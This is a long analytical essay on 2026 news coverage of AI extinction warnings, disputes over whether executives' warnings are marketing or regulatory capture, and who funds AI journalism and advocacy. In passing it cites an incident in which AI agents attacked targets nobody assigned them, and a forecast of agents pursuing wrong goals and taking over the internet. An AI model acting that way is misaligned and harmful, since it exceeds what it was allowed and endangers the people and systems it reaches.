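In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, academics and investors signed a one-sentence open letter that asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the major AI companies also signed, as Lennard (2026) recalls in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. TIME published its "The End of Humanity" cover within weeks.

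That sentence included no date, no account of how extinction might happen and no request to any particular company, so reporters had little to examine except the list of names. Amodei's 2026 essay gave them far more, with 3,800 words and a three-step plan that they could question line by line. But both times, the shortest and most prominent version of the story, on a magazine cover or in the first seconds of a broadcast, was about the end of humanity.

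Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also complained about the debate in 2023 and 2024, when "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts.

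Journalists framed that January essay in several ways. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led with the "real danger" of damage to civilisation. Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz read it as a threat assessment but also as a "positioning statement" from a company chief. Anthropic had shown Axios the essay before publication, much as companies do with new products. In the same sentence as the warning, the Axios article described Amodei in promotional terms, as "the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business".

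### Complaints from left and right

In the Intercept, Natasha Lennard argues that talk of existential risk conveniently draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. This objection applies whether or not the executives believe their own warnings. She also finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Her argument shows that the companies could benefit from the warnings, but not that they planned to. Whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms has to be tested with experiments.

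Karl Bode, who writes about technology and the media, blames reporters more than executives. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he describes a press in a "hysterical froth" over unsubstantiated claims and says words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously absent from the coverage. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he wrote that the New York Times had presented Coxon's resignation as a brave "rebellion" and that no journalist had asked Coxon how he voted.

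Bode has a point about the 10 percent figure, which he calls an off-the-cuff calculation. A broadcaster who repeats such a number should explain where it came from. But he overstates his case. He mocks Coxon for spending only four months at Anthropic and leaves out Coxon's time at OpenAI. He also keeps describing the fear as software becoming sentient, when Amodei's scenario requires only capable agents that pursue the wrong goal. And he accepts that worry about the speed and scale of automated hacking is "broadly authentic", which is close to what the Hugging Face incident was about.

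The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. If so, reporters should discount the industry's promises of cures as heavily as its warnings. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also calls extinction a story that the industry imposed. That gets the order wrong, since transhumanists and academics were warning about extinction before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

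Conservative critics also complained of panic. A Fox News column accused the broadcasters of wanting to scare viewers with "forecasts, not facts". Jorge Bonilla, of the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, suspected that coverage on ABC and NBC was part of a media campaign for regulatory capture, and praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. But Fox's own podcast had spread news of the "dire warnings" eight days before the column appeared, and Fox later interviewed Coxon. *Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!*, from the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), is one hostile viewer's summary of 20 hours of the network's programmes from the week to 20 September. It concluded that Fox's hosts had defended the AI industry, but did not count how often they did so.

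Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, makes the complaint that best fits the broadcast openings: the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Someone who heard only those openings would have learned that executives were alarmed and the president wasn't, but not how to judge between them. Better material was available. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and Amodei linked to it. A good report would have explained that the incident is evidence that agents can attack targets nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence that they will kill everyone.

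### Are the warnings marketing?

Several writers argue that the warnings are a way of selling AI. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that warning that AI could destroy humanity implies it is powerful enough to deserve enormous investment. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) focuses more on politics, arguing that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

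These accusations combine two motives that would lead to different behavior. A company that only wants to advertise its product should prefer vague warnings and no binding rules, while one that wants regulatory capture should welcome rules if they hurt its rivals more. The table compares both motives with sincere concern.

| | Advertising | Regulatory capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
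| Warnings | Vague and flattering to the product | Specific enough to justify a rule | Specific enough to prove wrong |
| Binding rules | Opposes them | Wants rules that burden rivals more | Wants rules that also restrict itself |
| Voluntary steps | None that cost anything | Cheap ones | Some costly ones |
| Employees | Repeat the company's message | Repeat the company's message | Some criticise the company or resign |

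The 2023 statement fits the view of such warnings as advertising fairly well, because it was vague and its signatories gave up little by signing it. Amodei's more recent statements don't fit that view. His forecast will look wrong if, by September 2027, agents are still nowhere near able to take over the internet. His demands have also become more binding. In January he thought transparency laws were the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and let the government block risky training. He reports that the evaluators have started work. He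 still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei used the letter's phrase in his title six weeks later. Coxon's resignation is hard to see as advertising, since few companies would want a departing researcher to accuse them of gambling with people's lives.

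The evidence is weaker for the other executives. Musk and Altman each endorsed Amodei in a short post, which required almost no sacrifice. Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons. AI stocks fell during the week of warnings, as Lennard acknowledges. Anthropic's sale went ahead in November and raised about $81 billion, the biggest ever according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The warnings clearly didn't ruin the company's appeal to investors, but the sale doesn't show that they increased it.

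If an AI company that warns about its technology also supports binding rules, its warning is less likely to be advertising, but a reporter still can't tell whether the company is sincere or seeking regulatory capture. Suppose she starts out thinking all three explanations equally likely. She expects a company to support binding rules 80 percent of the time whether it is sincere or seeking capture, but only 20 percent of the time if it just wants publicity. When the company does support them, the probability of advertising falls from 33 to 11 percent, while sincerity and capture rise to 44 percent each. The percentages are invented, but sincerity and capture stay tied whenever the company would be equally likely to support the rules under either explanation.

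Regulatory capture is a reasonable suspicion. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40 percent for one with sales of $50 million. The burden on smaller companies therefore depends largely on whether the rules cover them, and Amodei's plan targets companies at the frontier. A slowdown also favours whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

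Sacks meant his dare to settle the question, but it is a better test if a company accepts than if it refuses. Slowing down alone, at real sacrifice, would be strong evidence of sincerity. A company that refused might be cynical, or it might reasonably believe that its rivals would overtake it and leave the world no safer. Anthropic has done something in between, taking voluntary first steps without halting.

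Berkowitz suggests that the companies may also have publicly put safety first in the hope of avoiding a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were urging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. This motive would help explain why rivals that rarely agree came together in a single day, and it doesn't rule out real fear.

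An executive with any of these motives can still be right about the risks. Amodei acknowledges that his company's warnings get it accused of "hype" and regulatory capture. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the idea that he stokes fear to protect his market position, but her main reason is that his writing seems honest. Karpf's approach is more useful to a reporter. He is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but still asks why the industry should police itself.

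### Who got to disagree?

No one appears to have published a systematic count of the guests and sources in the September coverage. The table covers a handful of items, and for the two broadcasts it relies on the passages that Fox News chose to quote in a column about media panic.

| Item | Who disagreed | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| NBC's "Today", 14 September | Nobody in the quoted passage | – |
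| ABC's "World News Tonight", probably 14 September | President Trump | The fears are a hoax |
| Schwartz, Wall Street Journal, 14 September | President Trump | Regulation would bankrupt the industry and help China |
| Berkowitz, Axios, 13 September | Sacks, an investor | A slowdown helps China and may be regulatory capture |
| Lennard, the Intercept, 14 September | The writer | Present harms matter more |

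In the news items, the opposition came from a politician and an investor, who both argued mainly about regulation and China. Neither offered a technical reason to think the danger was small. Critics who focus on present harms had to make their case in opinion articles and newsletters.

NBC booked a guest who had given a hopeful account of AI, though viewers may not have realised it. Guthrie asked Josh Tyrangiel of the Atlantic how worried people should be, and he answered "Extremely worried". Tyrangiel wrote *AI for Good*, and in May PBS interviewed him about how AI saves lives and billed the interview as the case against AI doomerism. He may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face incident, or he may hold both views, as Amodei does.

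Trump met the executives for lunch on 29 September, two weeks after his "hoax" posts, and they spoke to reporters together afterwards. According to the breakdown by speaker in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), Trump spoke 57 percent of the transcript's 6,215 words. Seven technology executives shared 19 percent, and Amodei, whose essay had brought the companies together, spoke 110 words, or about 2 percent. Apart from the reporters, the only other person who spoke was House Speaker Mike Johnson.

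None of the objections in the table mentioned that people die while they wait for better medicine, which optimistic transhumanists would have raised as an argument against a slowdown. Amodei's own essay included the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

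## Who pays for AI journalism, and does it change the coverage?

Foundations that worry about AI now pay some of the journalists who cover it, and AI companies pay for engineers and software in other newsrooms. The foundations' money clearly affects which subjects get reporters. There is much less evidence that either kind of money changes what reporters write.

### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, runs a one-year fellowship for people who want to report on AI. According to the center's *Fellowship* page, fellows spend three months on a course about AI and journalism, then nine months reporting full-time in a host newsroom. Tarbell pays most of them between $75,000 and $120,000. Hosts have included TIME, CBS News, Bloomberg, the Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

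Tarbell also gives reporters grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual projects. In October 2026 it announced something much bigger. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that it will give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. That is about 25 times what it had awarded in grants over the previous four years, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. (The earlier total of $400,000 can't include fellows' pay, since 16 fellows on the current minimum would cost $1.2 million a year.)

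The first two grants support work at NPR, the American public radio network. Its Power and Influence team receives $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new show made with NPR by the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, receives $480,000. Roose is a former New York Times columnist, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat his conversation with the Bing chatbot as the start of the panic. The hosts call their approach "AI realism". They plan to take AI workers' warnings of catastrophe seriously, but say they have "always resisted being doomer journalists", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026).

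Newton had already worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, Platformer, and Roose says Tarbell did not interfere with editorial decisions. This is only partly reassuring, because a funder that picks journalists whose outlook it already likes has no need to interfere.

Most of Tarbell's funding comes from one source. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants worth about $26 million.

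| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | $39,000 | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, manages the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and that provides much of the funding for work on AI risk.

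The smallest named share, $150,000, is the easiest to confirm. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records a grant of the same amount. It lists the purpose as reporting grants to established journalists covering "current & future harms from AI", and doesn't mention the fellowship.

Coefficient's 89 percent share is less certain. Good Ventures' *Training for Good*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, confirms $999,000 for the fellowship in September 2023, up from the $575,000 that Open Philanthropy first announced. But this is only about 4 percent of what Manifund attributes to Coefficient. Manifund also leaves out seven donors that the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists without amounts. Still, Coefficient's dominance is hardly in doubt, since Tarbell names it as its largest donor. Even if Coefficient had given only half of Manifund's figure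 and the seven missing donors had given $2 million between them, Coefficient's share would be 70 percent.

Good Ventures lists the 2023 grant under building up the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The funder therefore expected more reporting on AI to serve a cause, rather than supporting journalism for its own sake. That motive is normal for a foundation, but it is also a good reason to tell readers about the grant.

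### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against several nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, funds Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection.

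Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving, a former executive editor of TIME, said Coefficient had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and the Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows work under the host's editors, but wouldn't discuss them on the record. An executive at another outlet that has worked with Tarbell accused OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". OpenAI declined to comment.

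OpenAI was right about the disclosure. NBC should have mentioned from the start that the Future of Life Institute had given money to the organisation paying the reporter, because readers of a story about the institute's treatment would want to know that. But the complaint gave no reason to think anything in the story was false, and the institute's contribution was small and meant for a different programme.

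The 0.6 percent figure somewhat understates the connection, because Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He and the institute together account for nearly 9 percent of the money in Manifund's list, although Tallinn gave more than a third of his share after the NBC story. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so the label in Tani's headline, "AI critics", describes the fellows' funders too simply. His investment doesn't make Tarbell's fellows Anthropic's agents, and Tani notes that some of their stories have criticised Anthropic too.

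A funder's stake in the subject of a story matters more than whether the story names the funder. Coefficient Giving supplies most of Tarbell's money and has a stake in how the debate over AI regulation turns out, but most stories about regulation don't mention it, so a newsroom that discloses only the funders a story names would usually leave it out. A better note for any article a fellow writes about AI policy would read: "The Tarbell Center pays this reporter's salary. Its largest donor also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI."

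Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. He discloses that his employer, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Money from AI companies

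OpenAI also funds journalism. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reported in October 2024 on a $10 million programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news and owns the Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI and Microsoft each put in $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits. The first five recipients included the Inquirer, the Minnesota Star Tribune and the Seattle Times.

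In September 2026, OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to the Lenfest AI fellowships, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Microsoft hasn't decided whether to continue its support after 2027. Including an earlier $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit newsrooms, OpenAI has committed at least $20 million to journalism since 2023. That is not far below the $26 million Manifund lists for Tarbell.

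The Lenfest money pays for engineers, who spend two-year fellowships building tools such as a chatbot that searches the Inquirer's archive or software to help the Seattle Times sell advertising. Lenfest won't fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing. None of the projects Nieman Lab describes involves reporting on AI, so OpenAI has less opportunity than Tarbell to choose what reporters cover.

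But the conflict of interest is more direct, because OpenAI is the subject of many of the stories. A newspaper can also come to depend on the credits. The Inquirer used AI to process more than 270,000 archive pictures at about five cents each, which would have cost it around $13,500 without the credits. That sum is noticeable for a local newspaper, though trivial for OpenAI. An editor who hopes to renew the grant might hesitate over a harsh investigation of OpenAI, even if nobody at the company asks for favours. The same worry applies to an editor who hopes to keep a Tarbell fellow for a second year.

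Some newsrooms take money from both sides. The Seattle Times is in the Lenfest programme and is also listed as a Tarbell partner newsroom. Google co-funds a separate programme at the Lenfest Institute (2026), which awarded $818,000 to ten news organisations for work with independent online creators.

Licensing deals, in which a publisher sells an AI company the right to use its articles, create another financial tie. In October 2024 OpenAI signed one with Hearst that covers more than 40 local newspapers, including the Houston Chronicle and the San Francisco Chronicle. TIME and Vox Media, the Verge's parent company, signed deals with OpenAI the same year. The AI company gets something of value for its money, so a licence looks less like a favour than a grant does. But a licence may affect coverage more, because a publisher can come to rely on the income and will eventually have to negotiate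 a renewal.

A publisher can also have a financial interest in an AI company losing a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Readers of the paper's AI coverage have as much reason to know about the lawsuit as TIME readers have to know about the licence.

Owners have more power than any grant-maker because they can replace the editor. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, bought the Washington Post in 2013, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, bought TIME in 2018. Amazon and Salesforce both sell AI products and have invested in Anthropic. Yet the Post was the most critical of the three newspapers that Vicsek and her colleagues studied, and TIME ran its "The End of Humanity" cover under Benioff. These examples count against the idea that owners with AI interests always get positive AI coverage, although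 nobody knows what either publication would have printed under a different owner.

### Reporting on present harms

Other foundations pay for journalism about harms that AI already causes. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting around the world, chose nine journalists for its 2026–27 fellowships and will give each up to $25,000. They will spend ten months investigating data centres and other infrastructure, surveillance, and the AI models that governments use to make decisions. The funders include the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network. Another funder is Humanity AI, a pooled fund whose wider aims include protecting workers' rights and strengthening journalism, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

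The Pulitzer Center states its opinions on the extinction debate more openly than Tarbell does. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives". It also requires every fellow to plan how the findings will reach affected communities and policymakers.

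None of this makes the fellows' investigations unreliable, but anyone who thinks Tarbell's funders compromise its journalists should have the same worry about the Pulitzer programme. Few of Tarbell's critics mention this. A reporter who wanted to investigate whether AI agents can escape human control, or to write about AI and longevity, would presumably be a poor fit for the programme.

### What can the money change?

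Funders most obviously affect which topics get covered. Tarbell's priorities for its $10 million include the leading AI companies, lobbying, AI policy, incidents, China and the labour market. They also include "AI's transformative potential", which is not among the six areas that *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists for its smaller reporting grants. Stories about curing disease or slowing ageing could fit under that heading, though neither list names them. If Tarbell spends most of the money on accountability reporting, the press will publish more accountability stories, even if every article is fair.

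*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, tries to show that funding affects coverage. The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Fellows also wrote about chatbots encouraging self-harm, data security, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres.

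The review has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the fellows' coverage differs from that of other AI reporters at the same outlets. If 40 percent of the fellows' articles were about safety and regulation, for example, that would be striking next to 15 percent for the other reporters but not next to 38 percent. The list of topics is also too broad to support the charge. It includes deepfakes, bias and energy use, which are present harms that critics of effective altruism usually accuse the movement of neglecting. If stories about extinction and electricity bills both count as evidence of the donors' influence, almost any critical article about AI would too.

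There are also too few fellows to explain the overall tone of AI coverage. If all 16 published one article a week for nine months, they would produce about 620, equal to about 4 percent of the roughly 15,000 articles a year in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country sample. They could have more influence if other reporters follow up on their stories, as may have happened with the NBC story, but not enough to turn generally positive coverage negative.

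Hiring is a stronger concern. Applicants must pass a work test and an interview with Tarbell before they meet any newsroom, so editors choose from people Tarbell has already approved. Tarbell says it judges them on journalistic ability and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". It then teaches them for three months. The course can influence which questions a young reporter thinks are important, so publishing the reading list and the names of all guest lecturers would make Tarbell's independence easier to judge.

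Outside funding also affects which newsroom jobs exist. The Examiner points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that can get an AI reporter for free but must pay for a hospital reporter will tend to cover AI more. The Lenfest programme has a similar effect on technical jobs. According to its chief executive, the fellow became the first full-time AI employee in every participating newsroom.

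Disclosure lets readers allow for these effects, though it doesn't remove them. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000, and it asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support but doesn't require it. A newsroom can forget, as happened in the NBC case. Making disclosure a condition of the contract would be a simple improvement, and the same condition could apply when AI companies give newsrooms cash or credits.

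Tarbell describes two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work, and one between itself and the newsrooms. Such firewalls are good at preventing direct orders, and neither Tani nor the Examiner reports a funder commissioning, changing or blocking a story. The Examiner even found fellows who wrote favourable articles about AI. One at the South China Morning Post reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study on the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users. An AI reporter ought to cover both, though the Examiner treats the second article as a mark against the first.

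A firewall can't stop people from guessing what a funder would like, and it works only between separate organisations. Tarbell has its own publication, Transformer, which the Civic Tech Field Guide lists as a Tarbell project. Transformer's editors therefore need a different kind of protection from the one Tarbell offers a host such as Bloomberg.

### How to test for an effect

Researchers could measure the influence of funding by comparing outlets before and after a grant with similar outlets that had none. The calculation is simple:

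effect = (change at funded outlets) − (change at unfunded outlets)

The subtraction removes changes that affected all newsrooms. For example, after the warnings of September 2026, almost every newsroom probably wrote more about catastrophic risk, with or without a grant. Invented figures for the share of AI articles that mention such risk show why the subtraction matters.

| | Before | After | Change |
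|---|---|---|---|
| Ten outlets with a grant | 5% | 9% | +4 points |
| Ten similar outlets without one | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

In this comparison, the grants account for only one point of the four-point rise at the funded outlets. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain used the same method to study the Sinclair group's purchase of local television stations in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, the ones Sinclair bought covered less local and more national politics, and their coverage moved to the right. A grant is a smaller change than a new owner, so its effects would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

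With 500 articles in each of the four groups (funded and unfunded, before and after), the margin of error on the one-point estimate would be more than four points either way. Researchers would need roughly 20,000 articles in each group to detect a one-point effect reliably, and even more because articles from the same newspaper resemble one another. Language models make it possible to code that many.

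The hardest part is choosing which unfunded outlets to compare with the funded ones. A newsroom that applies for a grant to cover AI may already have been planning to cover it more, so the best comparison is with outlets that applied and narrowly missed out. Tarbell could make this possible with little effort. Applications for its current round close on 11 December 2026, and it could score them, keep the scores and let independent researchers follow the coverage of the winners and the near misses. It could even choose at random between equally good applications.

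Each kind of influence needs its own comparison.

| Possible influence | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Topics | The mix of AI stories at funded outlets and at near misses, before and after the decision |
| Hiring | The number and backgrounds of AI reporters at the same two sets of outlets |
| Disclosure | How often funded articles name a funder with a stake in the subject |
| Text | Articles by fellows and by their colleagues about the same event, coded without bylines |

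To test whether OpenAI's money affects coverage, researchers could also compare how the same newspaper covers different AI companies. If a newsroom in the Lenfest programme became gentler towards OpenAI but not towards Anthropic, the grant would be a likely explanation. Google would be a poor comparison because it funds newsrooms too. Researchers should examine which stories the newspaper didn't pursue as well as the tone of those it printed, perhaps by checking whether it covered major lawsuits and safety incidents that its competitors reported.

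Funding could affect coverage without making it worse. Funded reporters might write more about AI's dangers because their funders worry about those dangers, or because the reporters have more time to read and understand technical papers. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, writes in a review on Manifund that its journalists have read the paper beforehand and make far fewer factual errors than most reporters he deals with. He is both a donor and the kind of person they quote, so his praise proves little. Researchers could test his claim about errors by asking specialists with different views on AI to check articles by Tarbell fellows and by their colleagues for mistakes, without telling the specialists who wrote which.

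## Who funds the advocates on each side?

A few wealthy philanthropists fund much of the research and campaigning on catastrophic AI risk, while a few AI executives and venture capitalists provide most of the money for the largest election campaign against strict AI laws. Critics of each group publish large totals for its spending. Some of these totals include money that donors have promised but not paid, and the largest includes donations that have little to do with AI.

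### The $2.879 billion estimate

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, estimated funding for work on existential risk at $2.879 billion on her website, AI Panic. She attributes about $2.034 billion of it, or 71 percent, to Coefficient Giving. But the total combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projected spending, so it does not measure actual spending.

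Adding up grants can count the same dollar twice when one funder gives money to another to distribute. In 2015 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 to fund more of the research proposals the institute had received, according to Open Philanthropy's page on a later grant. Counting both this grant and the grants the institute made to researchers with the money would give a total of about $2.4 million, twice what Coefficient gave.

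Projected spending may never happen. Suppose a donor gives a foundation $10 million, the foundation passes $6 million of it to a laboratory, and the donor plans to give another $5 million next year. Adding these up gives $21 million, but the donor has paid only $10 million. If, using invented shares, transfers made up a tenth of Weiss-Blatt's total and projections a quarter, about $1.87 billion would be money already paid. The real correction could be larger or smaller.

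Weiss-Blatt's figure for Coefficient, $2.034 billion, is at least believable. Coefficient has given away $7 billion since 2011, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, much of it for global health and animal welfare. Her figure would be 29 percent of that $7 billion. The growth in her total is harder to explain by grants alone. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported her estimate for a similar group of donors as "more than $1 billion". Coefficient expected to give about $2 billion to all its causes in 2026, and set aside half of that for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on global health. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from projections and a wider count.

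Even a corrected total would be a poor measure of influence on the media, because the money pays for such different things. The table lists a few examples. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the first, which comes from several funders. The others are grants from the Future of Life Institute, most of them listed in Kindora, a database of grant-makers.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
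|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Technical safety research and building up the field |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2.95 million | Better public information |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1.5 million | Policy research on AI and global risks |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1.1 million | Conserving biodiversity |
| Foresight Institute | $247,000 | A course on imagining future worlds |

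FAR.AI's funding also consists of commitments, which may be paid over several years. Counting the institute's whole budget as AI-risk money would include the biodiversity grant, which isn't about AI. Technical research dominates this small selection but may not dominate the field. Coefficient's own categories don't neatly separate research from communications. According to Manifund, one of Coefficient's open calls for proposals covers training, coworking spaces, career advice and media.

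### Should reporters name the donors?

Weiss-Blatt thinks reporters should tell their audience about this money. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationality, are behind many of the warnings, and that journalists rarely mention either. The rationality community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and the LessWrong forum. She wants journalists who write about fears of out-of-control AI to ask who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. She wants them to situate the advocates' "warnings within the networks that produce them", not to denounce every such claim.

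The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, so a reporter who describes it as a small nonprofit is misleading readers.

Naming an advocate's community is harder to defend than naming their funders. Reporters don't normally tell readers which school of philosophy an economist prefers. Membership of a movement is also often a matter of opinion, whereas a grant has a date and an amount. A researcher can share effective altruists' worries without taking their money.

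The rule would also be fairer if it covered everyone, since optimists have donors too. Weiss-Blatt directs her questions at people who warn about AI, and writes that optimists build while doomsayers try to stop them. When the New York Post wrote about the spending of "doomers", it quoted Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, an advocacy group with close ties to AI investors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the newspaper didn't mention who funds his group.

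Coefficient agrees with the criticism that AI safety is fragile because too few donors support it, according to a summary of its argument in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It thinks the remedy is more donors, because it considers the field badly underfunded for the size of the risk. A field can be too small for its task and still be large enough to get far more attention than a critic who has no funding.

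Much of the newer funding for AI safety comes from people who own shares in AI companies. The Next Web observes that "the source is the same handful of companies", whether the money arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate donations. Donors who pay for warnings about AI may therefore get richer as AI advances, which doesn't fit the picture of a movement hostile to the industry.

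### The $43 billion machine

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a far larger figure. In the executive summary of *The $43 Billion Machine*, the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, writes that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic has spent $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. About 86 percent of the total has therefore been committed but not spent.

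The promised money comes mainly from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Fortune (2026), using Forbes estimates, put the wealth of six of them at $3.7 billion each in January 2026. If the seventh had the same amount, the pledges were then worth about $21 billion. A later rise in Anthropic's value could explain the higher figure, but a fall would reduce it. The pledges aren't legally binding and don't commit the money to AI policy. Amodei has presented giving by the rich as a response to inequality.

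The $5.9 billion is also too broad. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient, but Weiss-Blatt, a critic of Coefficient, attributes only $2.034 billion in existential-risk funding to it, even with projections. If both figures are right, at least $1.9 billion of Coefficient's grants went to other causes. Removing the pledges and those grants reduces the $43 billion to about $4 billion.

Buzzetti counts more than $611 million in political giving, $135 million of it connected with Dustin Moskovitz. That total probably includes donations unrelated to AI. His list of other funders includes Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, an early backer of OpenAI and one of the best-known optimists about AI. Hoffman's support for Democrats is a poor measure of how much money goes to AI safety.

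Buzzetti also gives the same percentage for two different groups of donations. In the summary, 99.8 percent of the $611 million went to Democrats. The press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, applies that figure to donations by Anthropic's founders, board members and employees. Two such different groups are unlikely to have exactly the same split. Neither group includes Anthropic's own political spending, some of which has helped Republicans.

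Pixel Envy reports that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. If readers should know about Moskovitz, they should also know about these ties.

### The campaign against strict AI laws

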